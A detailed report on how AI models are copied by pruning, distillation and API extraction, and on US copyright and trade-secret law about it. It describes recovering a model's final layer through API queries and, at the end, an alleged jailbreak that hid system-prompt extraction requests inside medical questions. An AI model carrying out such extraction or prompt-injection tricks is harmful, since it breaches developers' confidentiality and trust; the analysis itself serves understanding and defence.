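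Suppose one expert handles 10,000 tokens and adds 0.02 to each on this measure, while another handles only 200 but adds 0.5 to each. Pruning by usage count would delete the second expert, while REAP would delete the first. Attribution scores have the same weakness as usage counts because they add up an expert's routing shares without measuring what it contributes when it runs.

| Kimi K2 | Writing code | Fixing real software bugs | Using tools | Multiple choice |
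|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 63.1% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 78.0% |
| Half the experts, chosen by frequency | 5.6% | 0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Half the experts, chosen by REAP | 62.4% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 64.3% |

The copier in Guha Neogi and colleagues' scenario would probably have ruined Kimi K2 by pruning it, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning could have repaired it. With REAP, the copier would have kept almost all the coding ability without fine-tuning, but the pruned model was still worse at using tools and answering general questions. When Lasby and colleagues scored models on general web pages instead of code, several of the pruned versions could no longer write coherent code.

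Tseng and colleagues at Amazon improved on REAP with a method called HOPE, which scores pairs of experts as well as single ones. If the router often picks two experts together and both contribute a lot, HOPE counts deleting both as a greater loss than the two separate losses combined. It then deletes the set of experts with the lowest combined score it can find. With half of the experts deleted, its models beat REAP's on a hard test of agentic coding every time, by 2.8 points on average. Pruning by simple frequency counts came last in 43 of their 54 comparisons.

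The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-35B, which was pruned by half after its experts were scored on records of coding agents at work. When experts were chosen by frequency, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 92% to 2%, while HOPE kept it at 92%. However, the HOPE-pruned model's score on MMLU still fell from 65% to 43%.

This kind of pruning needs no labelled data and little computing. HOPE's choice stabilises after about 10,000 prompts, which the model processes only once. For someone who already has the weights, pruning takes far less computing than Nvidia's method, although it gives a narrower model.

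A copier might start with quantisation instead of pruning. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, without deleting any weights. Lasby and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B scored 81.4% on a coding test at full size, 78.0% with half its experts removed, and 80.5% with every expert stored in 4-bit numbers, a quarter of the original size. Combining the two methods cut the model to an eighth of its size, and it scored 77.6%.

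### Entangled experts as a defence

Guha Neogi and colleagues propose training models so that pruning ruins them. Their main idea is entangled experts, in which several experts share the knowledge each task needs. The developer could penalise experts whose internal workings differ too much, or route each task through overlapping groups. No expert would then stand out in the log, and deleting any of them would damage the model.

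They tested this only in what they call preliminary experiments. Deleting even a few entangled experts pushed accuracy below 60%, and fine-tuning did not restore it. A chart shows the effect for GLUE, and they report similar trends on the other two tests without giving numbers. They do not say which model they entangled, how they trained it, or how well it performed before pruning. They also say every experiment started from published models, and nobody had entangled Mixtral's experts when training it. The result is encouraging, but the description lacks the detail needed to repeat the experiment.

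Guha Neogi and colleagues describe entanglement as partial redundancy, but if several experts hold the same knowledge, deleting one should do less harm. The defence needs each expert to hold a different piece of what the task requires. Experts in ordinary models already cooperate in this way to some extent. Tseng and colleagues found that, in one model, the scores for pairs of experts averaged a third of the size of the scores for single experts, and their method prunes better because it takes the pairs into account. Guha Neogi and colleagues tested entanglement only against their own attribution score, so a pruner who scores pairs might get round it.

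An owner would also pay for the defence by giving up the chance to prune its own model into a cheaper product.

They also proposed, but did not test, letting customers fine-tune only through the owner's API or through small add-on modules. This could restrain customers who never receive the main weights, but it would not stop someone who already has the file from fine-tuning it on rented chips.

### Ownership marks in pruned networks

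Chen and colleagues worried about a different theft, the copying of a network that has already been pruned. Their 27 rounds of pruning took a great deal of computing, which anyone who copied the result would avoid. They proposed hiding a signature in the pattern of deleted weights.

One method marks a pruned network by turning the owner's text into a QR code and representing the code's dark and light cells as kept and deleted weights. It leaves out the corner markers, which would reveal the code. It then finds the part of the network whose pattern is already most like the code and changes that part to match. The owner can later read the pattern, restore the markers and scan the code. In two small networks, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

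Fine-tuning alone does not disturb the signature, because it changes the surviving weights and leaves the deleted ones at zero, but further pruning can. When Chen and colleagues deleted another 20% of the weights in one network, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.0% and the code was still readable with a repair tool. In the other network, deleting another 10% garbled the word "signature" and lowered accuracy by less than one point, a loss a copier might well accept. A copier could also add weights back in the deleted positions. When Chen and colleagues tried this with random values, accuracy suffered before the code was hidden, but a copier could train the added weights instead.

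The signature also identifies whoever pruned the model, who may not be the original developer. A firm that pruned Lark's stolen weights could sign the result with its own name.

Chen and colleagues worked with small image networks. More recent work on language models includes *RouteMark* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint for recognising reused experts in a merged model. It lists deleting experts and pruning their weights among the kinds of tampering an owner should expect.

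### When a pruned copy becomes a different model

There is no fixed share of weights that must be deleted before a pruned copy becomes a new model. Mixtral pruned to one expert per layer keeps 16% of its parameters and has the same architecture as Mistral 7B, a separate model. But unless the pruner retrains it, every remaining weight still comes from Mixtral. Chen and colleagues' image network kept barely 1% of its weights and still did the original's job almost perfectly.

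Comparing the weights one by one is not reliable either, because a copier can reorder the units inside an expert. *RouteMark* lists this trick, which moves most of the weights to new positions without changing what the expert computes.

A pruned model can outperform the model it was made from, so a higher score doesn't show that it was developed independently. Nvidia's pruned version of Mistral NeMo has about a third fewer parameters than the original but scored 36.2% on a coding test, compared with the original's 23.8%. Retraining on Nvidia's own data presumably helped.

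A better test is how good the smaller model would have been without the original. Sreenivas and colleagues came close to running this test when they distilled the same original into two small models, one starting from its pruned weights and the other from random weights. The original's pruned weights gave a much better start. But the other model also learned from the original's outputs, so the experiment cannot show what Nvidia would have achieved without the original. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) makes the original's contribution even harder to isolate, because a dense model has no separate experts to compare with the original's.

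Mixtral with half its experts removed and no retraining is plainly still Mixtral. Each further round of training weakens its connection to the original, but no single round ends it. If a court or a licence set a threshold, a copier would know how much more training was needed to pass it.

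## How much of a model distillation can reproduce

Unlike a pruned copy, a distilled copy starts from its own weights and has to learn everything from the original's answers. Distillation reproduces a single skill well and a writing style even better. General ability is harder to copy, and the dispute over Chinese models is largely about how much of it their developers gained through distillation.

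### Learning from probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes distillation, a way to move the ability of a large, slow model into a small one that can serve many users. The paper argues that a model's probabilities for wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. For example, a network that labels photographs may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the chance it gives to a carrot. The correct label, "BMW", doesn't include this information, so the paper's method trains the small model to match all of the large model's probabilities.

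A confident model gives nearly all the probability to one option, which leaves the differences among the others too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues fixed this with a setting called temperature, T. They divided every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities:

q(i) = exp(z(i) ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(z(j) ÷ T)

Here z(i) is the logit for option i, and the denominator sums the numerator over all options. If the teacher's logits for three options are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At a temperature of 2, the logits are halved to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities are about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The ranking is the same, but the two less likely options now count for more in training.

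The student's penalty has two parts:

L = a × T² × (−Σᵢ p(i) ln q(i)) + b × (−ln r)

The first part compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, both at temperature T. The second is the ordinary training penalty, where r is the probability the student gives to the correct answer at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues got their best results when b was much smaller than a. A high temperature reduces the first part's effect on the student's weights by a factor of roughly T², or 400 at a temperature of 20, and multiplying by T² restores the balance.

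Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Training on the correct label alone would push the two wrong options down equally. At a temperature of 2, the teacher gives the second option 0.23 and the third 0.14. Training on these probabilities pushes the third option down almost twice as hard, because 0.14 is further from 0.33, so the student also learns that the third option is the worse mistake.

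Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's probabilities, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap. In another experiment, they removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted one number, its overall tendency to answer "3". It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. They chose the adjustment that worked best on the test set, so the 98.6% is somewhat inflated.

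### What a customer can learn from

This method needs the teacher's probability for every option. For a language model, that means every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 in GPT-4, at each step of an answer. Customers of a closed model do not get all of these probabilities, so what people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, as Lambert points out in Interconnects.

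The simplest form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers. If the teacher in the example were choosing a word, a customer who asked the same question 100 times would see the first option about 84 times, the second about 11 times and the third about 4. A student trained on those answers would move towards the same probabilities. But a distiller usually collects only one or two answers to each question, and long answers to the same question soon diverge, so most of the teacher's choices appear only once in the student's training data.

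Reasoning traces give the student more to learn from than final answers do. The answer to a difficult maths problem may be a single number, with no indication of how to reach it. A trace may run to thousands of tokens and break the problem into steps that a weaker model can imitate. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

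A teacher can also score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic said Claude had done for DeepSeek. A score contains far less information than a written answer, but it applies to the student's own attempt, including mistakes the teacher would never make. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek gained much from this, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to run at the scale reinforcement learning needs.

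Some developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. This restores much of the information available to Hinton and colleagues but, like their method, requires the teacher's probabilities, so it suits companies distilling their own models or open-weight ones.

### Recovering the weights themselves

Some researchers have tried to get the numbers themselves by querying a model. In 2016 this was easy for the simple models that cloud companies then hosted. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked several kinds, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability:

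p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w × x + c)))

Suppose the model has one input x, one weight w and one constant c. If the service returns 0.27 when x is 0, rearranging the formula gives c = −1. If it returns 0.73 when x is 1, then w + c = 1, so w is 2. Two answers are therefore enough to recover the whole model, and a model with 100 weights and a constant takes 101.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They had trained the original in their own account, so they took nothing from another customer. When a service returned only a label, without a probability, they needed up to 100 times as many queries for some models.

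The same approach does not work on a whole language model, which has billions of weights in many layers, with steps between the layers that ordinary equation-solving cannot undo. The last layer is an exception because it only multiplies a list of numbers by its weights to produce a logit for every token. The length of that list is the model's width, and the lists of logits can vary in only that many independent ways, however many prompts someone tries. Anyone who can see enough complete lists of logits can therefore work out the width and, up to some unavoidable ambiguity, the layer's weights.

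*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The attack found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. It relied on API features that let customers see some probabilities and shift the model's preference for chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

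The last layer is a tiny part of a large model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, it would hold 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. Theorists have turned to simpler systems. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines whether an efficient algorithm could copy hidden Markov models, a kind of language model dating to Claude Shannon's work in 1951, and a broader class of related models.

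Carlini and colleagues distinguish between matching a model's accuracy on some set of tasks and matching its output on every input, which they call fidelity. Someone distilling one of today's large models can realistically hope only to match its accuracy.

### Style and ability

In early 2023 many developers believed they could match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. The developers of Vicuna, one such model, claimed it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online.

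Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained one 81%, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. But the content was often wrong. Asked how one reinforcement-learning method improved on another, an imitation model produced the same kind of introduction and list as ChatGPT, and every point in the list was false.

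On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation training and 15% after training on the broad mix of conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues then trained the model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test, and its score rose to 27%, almost two-thirds of the way from its original score to ChatGPT's. The size of the starting model mattered more than the amount of imitation data.

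Their explanation is that a model gets its knowledge from its main training, which uses perhaps a thousand times more text than fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already knows. However, they used only simple methods, and ChatGPT did not yet write out long reasoning. Both limits matter for judging distillation today.

### Reasoning traces since 2025

Distillation improved sharply once developers had reasoning traces to train on. DeepSeek published traces along with its R1 model's answers in January 2025, and distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that this distillation takes about 4 billion tokens. It compared the results on AIME (a competition for school mathematicians), MATH (a set of competition problems) and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science).

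| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more in total. The smallest student reached most of its teacher's score on MATH but was little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. Reasoning in familiar steps transferred much better than scientific knowledge. That fits Gudibande and colleagues' explanation, but the Qwen models were already good at mathematics, so the scores do not measure what distillation alone added.

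Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, later measured that gain directly by training the general-purpose version of Qwen 7B on 10,000 of R1's answers, with and without the reasoning behind them.

| Qwen 7B | Competition maths | Science and maths exam | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
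| Trained on R1's answers and traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| R1 itself | 91.6% | 87.1% | 74.9% |

Training on the answers alone made Qwen worse on every test. The traces raised its exam score by 15 points, about a quarter of the gap to R1, but hardly improved its maths. DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model did far better at maths, partly because it had much more data. R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens in this experiment, so 10,000 of them contain about 61 million tokens, compared with the 4 billion Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had also started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

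Closed models' reasoning summaries are still useful for distillation on some tasks. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning text from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on grade-school maths problems rose from under 1% to 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH problems it reached only 12% to 16%, and it would have reached about 11% with questions and answers alone.

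Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov went further and generated plausible reasoning to fit the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A Qwen model trained on the result scored 43.7% on the science and maths exam, compared with 27.6% for one trained on the answers alone. They presented this as evidence that hiding the reasoning doesn't protect it, but Qwen had scored the same after training on R1's publicly readable traces, and R1 had also helped to generate the new reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini therefore added nothing beyond what R1 supplied on this exam, though it added about 4 points on competition maths. It made much more difference when the researchers replaced R1 with a weak open model, raising the exam score from 19.7% to 31.6%.

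A student can improve in this way without learning how its teacher reasons. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that a higher score does not show that anyone has recovered the teacher's original reasoning.

The strongest teacher is often not the best one either. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) explains that a small model may be unable to use a correct solution whose steps are too difficult for it. It proposes showing the student part of a solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. In *TraceForge* (2026), with the same questions and answers, traces generated in a style familiar to the student taught it better than the teacher's own traces, by 3.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. Replacing the Claude and OpenAI answers with ones from a Qwen model made essentially no difference. An estimate of what a Chinese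 developer gained from Claude therefore has to account for what it could have learned from an open model instead.

### How much Chinese developers gained

The NSA, CISA and FBI said distillation had significantly shortened the six Chinese companies' development and cut its cost, but they published no figures for the time or money saved.

Epoch AI roughly estimated how much computing distillation saves by comparing the distilled Qwen models with models that had reached the same scores through more training. On GPQA, distillation seemed to save several times the computing used in the main training run, and on MATH the saving was more than a hundredfold. This gap suggests the result depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI thought savings of several times were possible across a wide range of abilities, but called its evidence "shoddy". One of its examples was Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat the best open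 models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of the reason. Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably makes up for some of a tenfold shortage of computing, but not all of it.

That would be a large benefit, but people who build models with distilled data tend to estimate a smaller one. Lambert describes how a developer might use about a million prompts with good completions early in fine-tuning, to get the student started on a kind of task before the longer work of reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter most when a model moves into a new field where American models are far ahead, and gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example.

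A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra makes a stronger case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes, so a student model that never solves a task has nothing to learn from. Distilled examples supply the first successes. A developer without a teacher model could instead have its model try each task many times and train on the rare correct attempts. This takes more computing but works. DeepSeek did something similar before it finished R1, training a version with reinforcement learning alone and no examples of reasoning. The researcher admits that this was less efficient and gave slightly odd results.

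This shows that a developer can learn to build a reasoning model without copying anyone's traces. DeepSeek may still have learned from American models, because the model it started from was trained on vast amounts of text, some of which other AI models may have written. The Zyphra post raises the same doubt about a recent Microsoft model that supposedly developed its reasoning from scratch. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so its researchers have some interest in playing down the practice.

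The post also compares distillation with the American companies' practice of paying firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire Chinese experts for the same work, but collecting a model's answers is far cheaper and easier. If this is right, cutting off their access to Claude would raise their expenses and slow their progress, but not stop it. Because the leading companies are only months ahead, that delay could still be worth a lot to them.

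Sokhansanj doubted the effect of distillation partly because DeepSeek built strong models with few exchanges with Claude, and Lambert thought those exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Both may have underestimated their effect. If the 150,000 exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for Moonshot and MiniMax, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to what it takes to distil R1 into a much smaller model. But many of its requests asked Claude to grade answers or reword sensitive questions, and those exchanges were probably much shorter.

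### DeepSeek's teachers and the $5.6 million

At least nine of the twelve American models that the September advisory lists as teachers for V3 and R1 came out too late to have been used to train them. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. Sonnet 4.5 also came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say DeepSeek's distillation of it ended.

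The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 at the end of the year. Google's Gemini 2.5 previews could have contributed to the May version of R1, and Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2. But the advisory dates R1 to early 2025 and does not mention the updates. It also omits the most obvious possible source for the original R1, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had been available in preview since September 2024. Lambert recalls that when R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting hold of its hidden reasoning traces, an accusation that at least fits the dates.

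DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is for the original V3, so models released in 2025 are irrelevant to it. The list therefore does little to support the agencies' complaint that the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

The data would also have cost little, since 4 billion tokens of answers at $15 per million tokens comes to $60,000, about 1% of $5.6 million. The missing cost is large only if it includes part of what OpenAI and others had spent on building the teacher models. By the same reasoning, the price of every American model should include the cost of writing the world's books and web pages.

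The $5.6 million figure is misleading for the simpler reason that it covers only the official training run. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said the result excluded earlier research and experiments. If final runs took about the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and Z.ai, its total was between $24 million and $47 million, before salaries. Many people compared the $5.6 million with everything an American company spends, which would be wrong even if DeepSeek had never distilled anything.

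### Whether safeguards carry over

In the most direct experiment on whether distilled models keep their teachers' safeguards, Gudibande and colleagues gave their imitation models prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. The more ChatGPT conversations a model had trained on, the less offensive its replies became, because it had learned to decline in much the same way as ChatGPT. This contradicts warnings from both Kratsios and Anthropic that distilled models lose those safeguards. Refusing is partly a matter of style, which imitation copies best. According to Lambert, some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude for the same reason.

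The experiment tested only small models from 2023 for offensive language, so it is weak evidence about whether a strong student would refuse to help with a cyberattack. The conversations also came from ordinary users and included ChatGPT's refusals, which a distiller could easily delete.

According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also said distillation could remove a different kind of safeguard, the guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The best evidence for that concern is DeepSeek's alleged requests for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek was using Claude to build its own safeguard that the Chinese government would want but Anthropic would not.

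Sokhansanj wanted CAISI to study whether safeguards carry over to distilled models. That probably depends more on the developer than on the method. OpenAI paid to teach ChatGPT when to refuse, and Gudibande and colleagues' models picked up some of that behaviour from conversations that cost almost nothing to collect.

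## Which copies are unlawful in the United States

Most of the American law that owners could use against copiers is older than large AI models. It works best against people who sell or prune stolen weights, and worst against people who train a new model on the original's answers. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the Boston lawyer Sarah Tishler wrote that she knew of no published decision directly on whether distillation takes a trade secret. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about insurance quotes, phone directories and a police database.

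### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would be the most useful right for an owner. If Larkmoor, the invented company, held copyright in the weights of its model Lark, it could sue anyone who sold the file, even a seller who didn't know where it came from. Publishing the weights would end trade secret protection but not copyright.

Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because a copyrighted work needs a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose applicant had listed a machine as its only author. Nobody at Larkmoor chose any of Lark's weights, but its engineers chose the architecture, the training text and the stages of training. Larkmoor could argue that these choices make the weights a human work, as a photographer's choices do for a photograph. The comparison is imperfect because engineers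 cannot predict any of the weights, whereas a photographer can see roughly what the picture will be.

Larkmoor might also compare the weights to machine code, the strings of numbers that computers run. American courts have protected machine code since the 1980s, though hardly anyone can read it, because it is a mechanical translation of text that programmers wrote. Weights are not a translation of anything Larkmoor's engineers wrote. The closest thing to a source text is the training data, most of which belongs to other people. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, which fairly describes numbers whose only purpose is to make a program work. Henderson and Lemley, who studied AI companies' terms of use, conclude that weights are largely uncopyrightable. No American court has ruled on whether copyright protects weights.

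If a court held that copyright protects weights, a pruned file would probably infringe. A copyright owner controls derivative works, which include abridgments, and deleting half of Lark's experts produces something like an abridgment. The remaining weights are also copies, though a judge would not decide infringement just by counting them.

Compulife, which makes a program that compares life-insurance prices, sued competitors who had copied 84% of the program's code. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, Judge Brasher (2024) applied a three-step test: break the program into parts, remove whatever copyright does not protect, and compare the rest with the alleged copy. The competitors had copied 27 of the 347 lines that the trial judge had found protectable, or 7.78%. The appeals court agreed that this was not significant copying and rejected Compulife's argument that the copied lines mattered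 because the program needed them for key functions. However, it told the trial court to consider whether the arrangement of the code as a whole deserved protection.

A pruner who kept half of Lark's weights might therefore have copied a great deal that copyright protects or almost nothing, depending on which weights reflect the engineers' choices, and nobody knows how to work that out. The point about key functions would help someone who copied Chen and colleagues' heavily pruned image network, because copyright does not stop anyone from making a model that does the same job as the original.

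The files that come with the weights are easier to judge. Programmers wrote the code that loads a model, so a reseller who copies it without a licence can infringe copyright even if the weights are not protected. But the protection is limited. In *Compulife* the court denied it to an obvious label ("BirthYear") and to a standard way of using capitals, and a file listing a model's layers and dimensions consists mostly of such labels. A reseller could also write its own loading code instead of copying it.

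A seller of stolen weights may face a greater legal risk from novelists whose books the model has memorized than from the model's owner. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. After this training, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the weights already contained the book. If so, anyone who distributes the weights may be distributing copies of the book, and its author could sue. The same would apply to a developer that publishes its own weights.

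### Copyright in the answers

A distiller copies the text of the model's answers, first when collecting them and again during training. That could infringe copyright if the provider owned the text, but US copyright requires a human author and no human wrote the answers. A customer whose prompt contained a lot of original writing might own the parts of an answer that repeat it, but that would not give the provider any rights.

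Ross Intelligence, a start-up, lost a similar case because humans had written the text it used. To build a legal search tool that would compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, Ross trained it on memos that a contractor had based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence and ruled that it had infringed copyright in more than 2,000 headnotes. Ross appealed. Ross used a rival's text to train a competing product, which resembles distillation, but Thomson Reuters employs editors to write its headnotes, while Anthropic's answers come from Claude.

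### Stolen weights as trade secrets

Trade-secret law fits stolen weights much better. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a secret's value must come from other people not knowing it and not being able to readily discover it by proper means. Lark's weights qualify as long as Larkmoor guards them. It is unlawful to acquire a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it, or to disclose or use such a secret without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but the Act expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation.

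An engineer who sells Lark's weights breaks this law. So does a firm that buys them from a stranger at a tiny fraction of their cost, because the price alone should make it suspect theft. The firm's customers probably don't break the law, since they receive answers and never hold the weights.

Pruning does not help the firm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, treats selling a modified product as use of a secret if the product is "substantially derived" from it. Lark with half its experts removed easily qualifies. Heavy retraining would make the question harder, and no court has had to decide how much retraining it takes before a model is no longer "substantially derived" from the original.

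In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A company that hires someone who stole trade secrets is not automatically liable. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal source code. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again. The judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

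Leaks are harder to remedy than sales. Mistral could have pursued the person who leaked its Miqu model, but once hobbyists everywhere could download the weights, little secrecy was left to protect. An open-weight developer gives up secrecy by publishing its weights, so someone who prunes Kimi K3 in breach of its licence has not taken a trade secret.

A copier abroad may still fall under the Act if someone did part of the work in the United States. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court applied it to Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had obtained Motorola's secrets through engineers in Malaysia and marketed the resulting products at American trade shows. A court can order a defendant to stop, award the owner's losses and the defendant's gains, and add up to twice that sum for wilful theft. In extraordinary cases it can have officers seize the copied files before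 the defendant knows about the suit. These remedies are of little use against a company with no assets in the country.

### Public answers as trade secrets

To win a trade-secret case over distillation, an owner has to show both that the distiller used improper means and that it obtained a secret. A start-up that buys Lark's answers under its own name seems to have done neither. It resembles an ordinary reverse engineer, who buys a product and studies how it works. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the provider's terms makes this improper means. The Act counts breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as improper means, but Larkmoor only forbids customers from using Lark's answers in one way and does not ask them to keep the answers secret.

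A company that collects the same answers through false accounts is in a weaker legal position, because Congress lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Under the official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most states based their own laws, a reverse engineer must also have acquired the product "by a fair and honest means". Even so, using false accounts doesn't make the answers trade secrets.

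The other half of the *Compulife* case is the best precedent for model owners. Compulife let the public request quotes on its website, one at a time, but encrypted the database behind them. The defendants used a bot to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, then put them on their own sites. In 2020 the appeals court reasoned that Compulife had permitted the public to take as many quotes as a human could, but not as many as a robot could. *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) described it as the first federal appeals decision in more than five years to expand the liability of people who scrape websites.

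Sokhansanj describes only the stage at which the court let the claim go ahead. After a second trial, the judge awarded Compulife $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages, and in 2024 the appeals court upheld the trade-secret judgment. It held that conduct can be improper without being unlawful in itself. Compulife did not have to show what share of the database the defendants had taken, only that they had taken enough to threaten its business, and its falling sales supported that. One defendant had also got access by lying in an email, and the court held that being fooled did not make Compulife's precautions unreasonable.

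Much of this would help Anthropic. Claude's individual answers are available to customers, automated collection gathers far more than any person could, and Anthropic says the collectors lied to get accounts. But each insurance quote came straight out of Compulife's secret database, so the defendants ended up with a large piece of the secret itself. Anthropic's case is weaker here because 13 million of Claude's answers include none of its weights.

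Tishler quotes a theory that would close this gap by defining the secret as the "aggregate of learned representations" that the owner spent billions of dollars developing and lets others use only through its own service. But the student model develops its own representations, so a court would have to accept that an ability, such as writing good code, is information a company can keep secret while selling it to the public. The *Compulife* defendants had also copied the order of Compulife's code to make their bot work. That decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the leading AI developers are in California.

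OpenAI would have a better claim over the hidden reasoning that it accuses people linked to Moonshot of extracting. Someone who calculated a model's last layer through an API, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's permission, would also have obtained a secret. If they did so without permission, the case would depend on whether the calculation counted as reverse engineering.

Tishler also asks about a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it from a closed one. The Act applies to people who had reason to know that a trade secret was acquired by improper means. A start-up that adopts Kimi K3 now could hardly claim not to know about the American government's accusations, although an accusation doesn't establish that Moonshot took a trade secret.

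### Tricking a model into revealing its instructions

OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI service for doctors, brought the first prominent cases claiming that jailbreaking was trade-secret theft. It wanted to protect its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Louis Mullie, a co-founder of the Canadian competitor Pathway Medical, of opening an account with the credentials of a medical professional in Florida. Mullie allegedly hid requests for the instructions inside medical questions, in one case asking what "prescription" to write so that another AI would answer the same way. According to the complaint, Pathway used the service again while OpenEvidence was banning the account.

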